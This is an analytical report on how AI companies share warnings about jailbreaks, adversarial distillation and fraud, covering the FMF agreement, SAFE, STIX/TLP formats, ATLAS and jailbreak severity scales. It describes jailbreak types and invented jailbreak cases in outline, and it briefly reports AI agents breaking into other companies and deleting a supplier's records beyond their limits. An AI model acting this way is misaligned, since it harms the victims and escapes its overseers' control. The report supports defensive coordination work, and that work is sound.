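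Membership rules can increase the penalty for withholding. In a group of six where each warning goes to all the other members and still costs 2 to share, a firm gains 23 a round if everyone shares and 25 if it alone withholds. If expelled, it would lose the 23 in every later round. Even if the others notice only one lapse in ten, sharing is the better choice when *d* is about 0.47 or more. In a larger group, a firm loses more by being expelled, but the others are less likely to notice that it is withholding. AIS was large and voluntary, and one contributor supplied most of its data in 2024. Free-riding would produce that pattern, but the cost of joining and CISA's weak recruitment could also explain some of it.

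Competition can remove the gain from sharing. If helping a rival also costs the sender 3 in lost business, the total cost of sharing is 5, and two firms that share with each other are no better off than two that don't. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because they still have nothing to gain by cooperating.

### Which conditions carry over to AI providers

There are few leading AI providers, which should make sharing easier. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in May 2026, about as many as the C2 ISAC and far fewer than MAPP. The Forum's members deal with each other continually, and a company that never sends a warning would stand out. But a small group also leaves people out. One researcher said he joined the Conficker group a month late because nobody had invited him. AI resellers and developers outside the Forum are similarly excluded.

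Competition is less of an obstacle to sharing when companies face the same attacker, as the competing domain registries and antivirus companies that fought Conficker did. But Conficker threatened their own customers and networks, whereas much AI misuse harms strangers. An AI provider that acts on a warning about a fraudster loses a paying customer, and the benefit goes mostly to people who would have received the fraudulent messages. In the example above, the 5 might be nearer 1 for the provider, and then sharing would not be worthwhile even if everyone did it, unless the provider valued its reputation or feared regulation. Sharing should be easier to sustain for stolen access keys or attempts to copy a model through its answers than for fraud against the public, because the providers themselves are the victims.

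AI providers' clearest advantage is central control. The Conficker group could not make millions of owners clean their computers, but a provider that receives a warning can act on it for all its customers from its own servers. It can also repair its service without giving anyone advance notice, so it doesn't need a programme like MAPP for flaws that affect only itself. But if a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the company that discovers it has to tell the others before they can protect their users, and each recipient is another possible leak. Like Microsoft in 2008, developers of open-weight models can't repair the copies that people already have.

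With so few companies, it would also be fairly easy to measure whether sharing works. Li and colleagues needed months of data from dozens of sources, but six providers could record how many of the accounts each had banned also appeared on another's list, how much later they appeared there, and how many of the bans were mistakes.

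## Which channels do AI companies use to share with each other?

The main formal channel between competing AI developers is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed in March 2025, 20 months after four of them founded the FMF. According to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year deciding what to cover and which legal protections they needed. During that time the FMF also tried a simpler method, helping to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

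The agreement is voluntary and open only to members. In June, the FMF's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that all six members had signed (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

### What members may share

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works or a way of corrupting training data.
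- **Threats** are attempts to get into or manipulate a model without permission. A member can share who it suspects, how they work and the indicators they leave behind.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

These categories leave out a lot of everyday misuse. The people behind the forty parcel-fraud accounts used the model much as any customer would, and a small fraud does not threaten national security or public safety, which are the FMF's stated concerns. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about political posts in Kenya also seems to fall outside the agreement. Companies can still warn each other about such cases, but they have to use other channels.

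The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope connects the teams who work on these particular risks and spares them a lot of irrelevant material. The poor quality of many cybersecurity feeds supports this argument. But the companies have no equivalent channel for fraud and propaganda, which fill much of their own threat reports.

### What a recipient may do with it

The agreement also limits how members use what they receive. The FMF lists nine permitted uses, which fall into four groups.

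| Purpose | Permitted uses | What a recipient might do |
|---|---|---|
| Catching attackers | Threat detection and security; monitoring and detection systems | Search for an attacker's indicators, build a profile of the group, detect unauthorised access |
| Repairing weaknesses | Safeguards; vulnerability assessments; incident response | Strengthen its filters, look for the same flaw in its own systems, prepare a response plan |
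| Building and testing models | Safe development of models; model evaluations; safety research | Train a model to resist an attack, add the attack to its tests, study why it works |
| Writing rules | Safety guidance development | Update its internal policies and compliance procedures |

If one member finds a jailbreak that makes its model give advice on growing a dangerous bacterium and sends the jailbreak to another member, the second company may try it on its own models and search its records for accounts that have already used it. It may also write hundreds of variations and train its next model to refuse them.

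A company that receives a jailbreak from a rival may not use it to get forbidden answers out of the rival's model, because the permission to look for flaws covers only the recipient's own systems. Its sales staff may not use the jailbreak to persuade a hospital that the rival's model is unsafe. It also may not use the rival model's unguarded answers to make its own model better at biology, since that would improve the product rather than its safety.

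Other uses are harder to classify. Amazon, for example, also hosts models from developers outside the FMF. If it received the jailbreak, it could probably add it to its own filters, which would protect customers who use those models on its cloud. But it probably couldn't tell the developers, who might need the details to fix their models elsewhere.

A sender would also struggle to discover a breach, because the recipient would be using the information internally. The FMF's published descriptions of the agreement don't mention a penalty. A company caught breaking the agreement could lose the other five members' trust and stop receiving their warnings, which may deter breaches more than a contract would in so small a group.

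### What the FMF has reported

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first reported results in February 2026, in its *Progress Update*. It said members had exchanged information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used this information to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the FMF added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them.

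Neither account includes the number of warnings members sent, the names of the companies that sent them, or how quickly recipients acted, and neither mentions an outside audit. An inspector general counted the participants in the US government's indicator feed, which is how outsiders know that companies left it. If FMF members gradually stopped sending warnings, outsiders would not be able to tell.

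The Future of Life Institute similarly wrote in 2025 that "details on implementation and use are unclear" for the agreement. The FMF has since published the list of permitted uses, which partly addresses this complaint. The Institute also reviewed companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for handling increasingly capable models, and found commitments concerning governments rather than competitors. Google, for example, aimed to share information with the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The Institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

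In February the FMF planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers, and it was still working on this in May. The Institute had found no public evidence that xAI, the most obvious candidate, systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. In November 2026 the FMF published a draft scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

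### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented use of the FMF's channel concerns adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when a developer trains a rival model on the answers of another company's model in breach of that company's terms.

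On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers and of disguising its methods (Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published its own evidence against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers. The three developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

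| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted to copy | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
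| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the traffic. Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within a day.

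The campaigns were hard for one company to detect. The traffic was spread over roughly 24,000 accounts and averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The developers bought access through resellers, whose accounts were spread across Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds, so Anthropic sent technical indicators to cloud providers as well as to other AI developers and the authorities. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, which strengthened Anthropic's conclusions about who was behind the accounts.

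In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share information on distillation. The story, which the Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. The companies were sharing only a limited amount, partly because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

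Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI policy for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House China committee in April that xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation. But xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the forum's agreement did not entitle it to its members' indicators.

### Does this protect the public or the companies?

Anthropic and Meserole argue that a copied model acquires the original's skills without its safeguards. A hostile government could then use the copy for cyberattacks, and so could anyone else if its developer published the weights. Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with distillation. That seems overstated, because his testimony also describes attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already using advanced AI agents.

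One unnamed person in the Bloomberg story said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Most Chinese models are open-weight and cheaper to use, so they attract customers who might otherwise pay for Claude or ChatGPT.

The way companies define the offence supports this suspicion. AI companies let outside developers distil their models to build products that don't compete with them, so whether distillation breaks the rules depends largely on whether the result competes. A small company that strips every safeguard from a non-competing product might cause more danger than a competitor while breaking fewer commercial rules. The worry about missing safeguards also applies to open-weight models in general, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released some. Those companies can test their own models for dangerous abilities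 and hold them back, but they can't control what a distiller publishes.

Nobody has shown how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, and the three American companies had provided no such evidence by April. DeepSeek's campaign, which drew much of the attention in Washington, made up less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, though OpenAI saw separate activity on its own service. In an April White House memo that ASIS International described, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distilled products could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If they only appear to match, the commercial harm may be larger than the security risk.

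Anthropic knew about the campaign before MiniMax's new model came out, so it could have tested the security argument in this case. Testers could have compared MiniMax's models from before and after the campaign on hacking tasks and on how often they refused dangerous requests. Anthropic's post reports no such comparison.

The better evidence of a security risk came in September 2026, when Anthropic described staff at another Chinese developer, Zhipu, trying to copy American models' hacking skills. Sharing indicators in a case like that clearly serves the agreement's purpose. The justification is weaker when the copied skills are general coding ones, although a model that writes good software is also more useful to hackers. Either way, the fraudulent accounts count as unauthorised access, so members can legitimately share them as threats. But an honest firm that sends thousands of similar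 requests, perhaps to build a test for its own software, could look like a distiller and lose access to several leading models at once.

### Who belongs to which channel

In the summer and autumn of 2026, other groups of companies proposed two more bodies. The table compares them with the FMF agreement and with direct contacts between companies, as of November.

| Channel | What it is for | Who is inside | Who is outside | Status |
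|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Warnings about flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Chinese developers, resellers | Running since March 2025 |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Lessons from security incidents, agents' misbehaviour and near misses | An alliance of over 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Draft published in August 2026 |
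| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Direct contacts | Anything two companies choose to discuss | Companies whose staff know each other or have a contract | Everyone else | In use |

### A shared record of agent failures

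On July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Nvidia and about two dozen other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. A week later the alliance proposed a set of guidelines called SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, invited public comments.

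SAFE would start with a confidential report from an organisation that has had an incident or a near miss. Reviewers would examine everything that might have contributed, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge. The alliance would notify affected organisations and look for recurring failures. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use. Warnings under the FMF agreement go to a few competitors, whereas SAFE is meant to turn many confidential reports into public advice.

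This suits agent failures, which the FMF's categories cover only partly. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said such failures often leave no flaw to patch and no signature to search for. He expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tries and fails to cross a boundary never makes the news.

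The companies with the most to report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had not joined the alliance as of October. Their agents caused the break-ins disclosed in 2026. Hugging Face, which suffered the best-known attack, helped write the draft.

One explanation is that the alliance also takes a side in the commercial argument over open models. It grew out of an open letter asking the White House to support open-source AI, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models "foundational to secure AI". A company that sells closed models may not want to report its most embarrassing failures to such a group. The draft is meant to ease this worry by treating open and closed systems alike and preventing any one vendor from controlling the findings. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter, so disagreement over open models can't be the whole explanation.

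At a conference in Prague, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was asked whether rivals would really share. He replied that success depended on the participants and that some companies would always ask whether sharing was good for business, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked about OpenAI's absence from the alliance, he said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

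A long membership list is weak evidence of sharing, since two contributors accounted for most of the swings in the US government's feed. GitLab, a software company, joined SAFE on October 19. Its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) describes the tools and documentation it could contribute, but no incident reports. With so many members, SAFE could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the original reports with a small review team and giving members only the resulting advice.

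### A standards body for the largest developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the plan on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It had apparently not launched by the end of November.

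*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and a federal regulator supervises it, but the AI companies have not said what powers their body would have. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked support inside the Trump administration.

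Under present plans, the authority would write rules but not pass warnings between companies. It could still improve sharing by defining what counts as an incident and setting how soon a developer must tell the victim. Companies handled both very differently in 2026. Nobody has explained who would receive the reports. In November, a government task force was working on national standards for the same purpose, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, so developers might end up with two sets of rules.

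Meta takes part in the FMF agreement but rejects common standards. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The founders of that proposed body don't expect to assess Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, but could do so later if their models became capable enough, according to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry fear that the body would become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially open-model developers, to help set standards. Someone who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry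 by founding one.

### Direct contact between security teams

Much of the publicly known sharing happened directly between companies. Examples include OpenAI's tip about Kenya, Anthropic's warnings about the dating-app studio, and the exchange in which OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

A direct message can be quick and can cover any subject, including the fraud and propaganda that the FMF agreement leaves out. Contracts cover some of these exchanges, like the agreements under which Anthropic shared indicators from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Without a contract, the sender has to trust the recipient to keep the details private and use them only for protection.

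These contacts also depend on individuals. A warning may not reach the right engineer if the only person who knew them has changed jobs, and a new company may have no one to call. Meserole nevertheless advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than founding new institutions. He runs one of those channels, but the slow start of the FMF agreement supports his point. His advice is less useful to companies that don't have such relationships yet.

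Distillation has probably widened some of these gaps. If an American company found a jailbreak that drew weapons advice from one of Moonshot's models, it would have no obvious channel for telling Moonshot, and its staff might not want to help a company they accuse of copying their work. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so other companies run these models for their own customers and would need the warning too.

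## How is an AI threat described so that another company can use it?

The Frontier Model Forum writes that managing AI risks requires "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". A channel between two companies can deliver a warning, but the engineer who receives it also needs something in it to search for or test.

### One warning from start to finish

The invented parcel fraud can serve as an example again. On Monday, November 2, provider A closes the 40 accounts that wrote fake delivery messages, and its staff decide to warn provider B. Neither provider knows yet that the same group has 20 accounts at B.

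A's staff first remove customer data from the warning, including names, email addresses and conversations, partly because the group may have signed up with stolen identities. They also remove the two prepaid card numbers, which linked 31 of the forty accounts. The card numbers would probably have been the quickest way to find the group at B, but B can use them only if the companies can match such details privately. The warning now contains the web address from the messages and a description of how the accounts behaved.

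Then they classify it, which determines who at B will read it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't cover small frauds, so A writes to B's fraud team directly. If the group had also used a jailbreak, A might have sent that part to B's model safety team, and neither team would have seen the whole case. Companies also use the same words differently, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for harmonised terminology. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for the paper ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the priorities they considered.

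A marks the warning for B and its clients only. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means the courier company named in the messages is not warned. After a lawyer reads the text, A sends it on Wednesday.

B searches its records. Four of the group's 20 accounts reach B's model through a cloud company, so B has no logs for them. Of the other 16, ten still use the web address in the warning and six have moved to a new one. B's engineers turn the description of behaviour into a rule, which finds four of those six but also flags 30 innocent accounts, mostly shops that translate their delivery notices.

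Reviewers at B then look at all 44 accounts. They cannot see A's evidence, so they have to judge from their own records. They close the ten accounts that match the address and three of the other four, which leaves the group with seven.

Finally, B should tell A what happened. A could then search for the group's new web address and narrow the description, which flagged so many shops. But B may not want a competitor to know how many fraudsters it had missed, and staying silent causes no immediate problem.

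### The format, the transport and the marking

Security companies already have standard tools for marking and sending warnings. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for writing threat intelligence so that any company's software can read it. It has different types of record for indicators, malicious programs, threat actors and so on. This is a simplified version of A's warning, with an invented web address:

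| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | This is something to search for |
| name | Fake parcel-fee page | A label for human readers |
| pattern | [domain-name:value = 'parcel-fee.example'] | Look for this web address |
| valid_from | 2026-11-02 | Start of the period in which the sign is useful |
| valid_until | 2026-11-16 | End of that period |
| confidence | 85 | How sure A is, from 0 to 100 |
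| object_marking_refs | TLP:AMBER | Who may see the record |

A second record could link this address to the group A suspects. STIX also has a record called a sighting, which B can use to tell A that it saw the address, how often, and on which dates, though companies are tempted not to send such replies.

TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a standard for sending threat records between companies. One company puts its records in a collection on a server, and another company's software regularly logs in and downloads whatever is new. The US government's automated indicator feed uses TAXII and STIX, the standard format for the records. Neither standard controls the quality of what participants submit.

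The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. It has five labels:

- **TLP:RED** is for the named recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER** also allows the organisation to tell clients who need to know.
- **TLP:GREEN** is for the wider security community, but not for publication.
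- **TLP:CLEAR** is for anyone.

In June 2026, the security company ZeroFox put the last label on *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), so readers could pass the report on freely. If A marked its warning TLP:RED, the engineer at B who received it couldn't show it to the colleague who runs B's filters. TLP:AMBER would allow that, but it also covers clients, an awkward category for an AI provider, which may have millions of them, including the fraudsters. The labels are only a convention, and they limit who sees a warning, not what a recipient does with it, so the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreed separately on permitted uses.

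### Requests, models and agents

STIX works well for the web address because the address is either in a record or it isn't. A request in ordinary language is harder to match because a fraudster can ask for the same text message in many ways, and STIX patterns compare values rather than meanings. Some jailbreaks are also spread over several messages. Microsoft found one technique that leads a model towards forbidden content through a series of harmless-looking questions, in fewer than ten exchanges, according to Business Standard.

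A could send B the numbers that software like Anthropic's Clio uses to represent a conversation's meaning. Both companies would need the same software, because different software usually gives different numbers for the same sentence. B might be able to reconstruct some of the customer's words from the numbers. A could also write a rule in plain English for B's model to apply. That is probably the most practical option, though B's model may interpret the rule differently from A's.

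A warning about a jailbreak also has to identify the model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the same attacks on four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. The model's name may not be enough, because a provider can change the filters several times without changing the name. The recipient also needs the date of the test, and should know which filters were on and whether the model had access to tools.

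STIX is least suited to describing incidents caused by agents. Suppose A wants to describe the agent that found a supplier's password in a retailer's old files and deleted the supplier's order records. STIX can record the network address the agent used and the files it touched. It has no field for what the retailer asked the agent to do, what limits the agent had, or the step at which it exceeded them. Another developer would use these details to test its own agents. Companies can add their own fields to STIX, but other companies' software will ignore fields it doesn't recognise.

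### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list of software flaws, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. Each column is a tactic, which is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and lists numbered techniques for achieving it. ATLAS links these techniques to case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations.

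An analyst could label the method the stranger used on the travel agency's booking assistant as a prompt attack that led to a data leak. A recipient would then know what kind of problem it was and could count it with similar ones, but the label wouldn't help them detect this particular method.

ATLAS is also organised around an attacker, so it is better suited to cases where a stranger tricks an assistant than to cases where an agent deletes records without any attack.

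In October 2024, MITRE and more than a dozen partners, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, started an AI incident sharing scheme connected to ATLAS. Organisations report incidents to MITRE, which removes identifying details before passing the reports to participants. The arrangement resembles the open-model alliance's SAFE proposal, with MITRE as the neutral party. Unlike direct messages, the scheme can be used by small organisations with no contacts at the big developers. The drawback is again lost detail, since a report without the victim, the product and the dates can be hard to act on.

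### Why companies wanted a severity score

A company that receives twenty warnings in a week needs to know which to handle first. For ordinary software, it can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST also maintains. Analysts score a flaw from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much it exposes, alters or disables. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot scored 9.3, partly because the victim didn't have to click on anything. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* credits CVSS with giving researchers a common language for setting priorities.

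Jailbreaks had no such common scale in the summer of 2026, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the trigger was a method Amazon researchers had allegedly found for getting the model to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the alleged jailbreak as narrow, unlike universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many kinds of harmful request.

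When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published a draft severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms. The company had an interest in a scale that would have rated a narrow jailbreak as less than an emergency, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, the FMF is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

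Raters give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood.

| Category | Component | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Severity | Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
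| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automatic attack |
| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores for the two categories add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. Two invented jailbreaks show why these limits matter. The first gets a model to help knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. It works for nothing else, but a novice can find it on a public forum and use it immediately. The second gets a model to find unknown software flaws and, separately, to write malicious software, as well as it could without safeguards. However, a specialist team needed months and privileged access to discover it, and an expert must guide the model throughout.

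| Component | Flooding websites | Finding flaws and writing malware |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of the capability-gain rule | Stays at the bottom | Cannot fall to the bottom |

Adding the scores would make the two jailbreaks equally urgent. But criminals already sell website-flooding as a service, so the first jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, however easy it is. The FMF says that companies should handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through their usual policies and security ratings, and that a 0 doesn't mean it is harmless.

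These are easy cases because every score is at one end of the scale. Real jailbreaks will need more judgement, especially about what "existing tools" can do. The raters will often work for the company whose model failed, and they could give a lower rating by assuming that attackers already have very good tools. A rating would be more useful to another company if the raters listed the tools they compared.

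Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same four components and five levels, from informational to critical. Scoring stops if the capability gain is 0, as in the first invented case. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which raters can raise for other reasons, such as a weakness the developer can't fix soon. Tom's Hardware notes how similar the two documents are but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the FMF's.

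### How it differs from CVSS

The basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so it stays the same as attackers' tools improve, whereas a jailbreak's rating depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a very serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would rate highly, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner can find the flaw.

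This moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it can also lower severity ratings while the total danger stays the same or grows. Under the FMF's rules, the alternatives include other models with fewer safeguards. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less serious, and careful developers have less reason to fix them. FAR.AI's results suggest that the gap between models is wide enough for this to matter.

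CVSS also measures damage to the system that contains the flaw and to systems connected to it. It suits the travel agency case, where the assistant gave away the agency's own records. The FMF's scale would probably give that jailbreak a capability gain of 0 because it doesn't make anyone a better hacker, even though the leak affected two travellers. CVSS is much less useful when the model's own system is unharmed and the victim has no connection to it. Business Standard reports that Microsoft thinks companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A recipient would therefore have to rate a shared jailbreak again for each product, since the same technique does more damage in an agent with access to customer records than in a simple chatbot.

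Neither scale answers the sender's most practical question, which is whom to warn. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a score that comes closer. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*),

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects for which the technique can be reused, and *F* the quality of the answers, all between 0 and 1. Suppose the website-flooding jailbreak works on all five of five vendors and all ten of ten models, but for no other subject, while the dangerous one works on one vendor and one model, for every subject. If both produce perfect answers, the first scores 7.0 and the second 6.65. That is a poor guide to danger, but a technique that works on five vendors' models means five companies need to know.

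### Warnings that spread the method

To check whether its own model is vulnerable, a company usually needs the jailbreak itself, and anyone who has the jailbreak can use it. The FMF's scale reflects this risk in the score for ease of discovery. If somebody posted the second invented jailbreak on a public forum, that score would rise from 0 to 3 and the simple total from 6 to 9, even though the model hadn't changed. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score.

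The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) considers certain results of its members' information-sharing too sensitive to publish and plans to give them to other organisations working on AI safety instead, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF's *AI-Cyber Workstream* adds that experts review everything on AI and cyber threats before publication.

Companies can reduce the risk of sharing a jailbreak by sending the warning in two parts. The first would give the type of harm, the models affected, the date and the rating, and could go to every developer that might be vulnerable. The second would contain the working text of the jailbreak and go only to a few named engineers who ask for it. If even that seemed too risky, the recipient could give the sender's staff a test account, and they could try the jailbreak on the recipient's model and report only whether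 it worked. The recipient would then have to trust a competitor with access to its model and knowledge of its weaknesses, and its engineers would still need examples to train a better filter.

A jailbreak found by someone outside the companies may not enter this system. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers lack effective ways to report what they find. Anthropic now takes reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but a researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models may have to file four reports.

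### Findings go out of date

The longer a company waits to share a threat, the fewer accounts the shared details will match. Suppose half of the parcel group's accounts switch to a new web address every three days. After *t* days, the share still using the old one is (1/2)^(*t*/3). After two days that is 63%, or about ten of 16 accounts, which is how many B matched on Wednesday. If A's lawyer had taken two weeks, the share would have been 4%, and B would probably have found one account or none. Habits change more slowly. If half the accounts changed their behaviour every 60 days, a description of that behaviour would still fit 85% of them after two weeks. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a company should send the address at once and take more time over the description.

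Old indicators can also hurt innocent people. A cloud company may give a fraudster's former network address to a bakery, which could then be blocked, and a phone company will eventually reissue a cancelled number. An expiry date like the one in the STIX record helps only if the recipient's software deletes the entry when the date passes.

Jailbreaks go out of date differently. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. These figures measure how long it takes to break a model, not how long a known jailbreak keeps working, but safeguards that improve so quickly presumably stop many older techniques too. The institute could still break every system it tested, so fixing the known techniques had not made any of them safe.

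A jailbreak that no longer works is still worth keeping, because a new version of a model can bring back an old weakness. Engineers can test each new version against the whole collection of old jailbreaks before release, whereas a list of abandoned web addresses isn't useful for this kind of testing. A warning about an open-weight model stays relevant even after a newer version comes out, because people can keep running the old one.

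## Can companies compare suspects without revealing their customers?

Provider A left two prepaid card numbers out of its warning about the parcel fraud because it had no private way to compare them with provider B's records. A can't freely send such details about everyone it suspects, because some suspects are innocent, and B can't send its customer list for A to check. Ideally, B would learn which of its own accounts had used either card, and neither company would learn anything else. Some cryptographic methods come close to this, though most companies that use them do so to measure advertising or protect passwords.

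### Why hashing protects little

The obvious approach is to exchange hashes. A hash function always turns the same data, such as a phone number, into the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. Two companies could hash their lists, swap the codes and look for matches.

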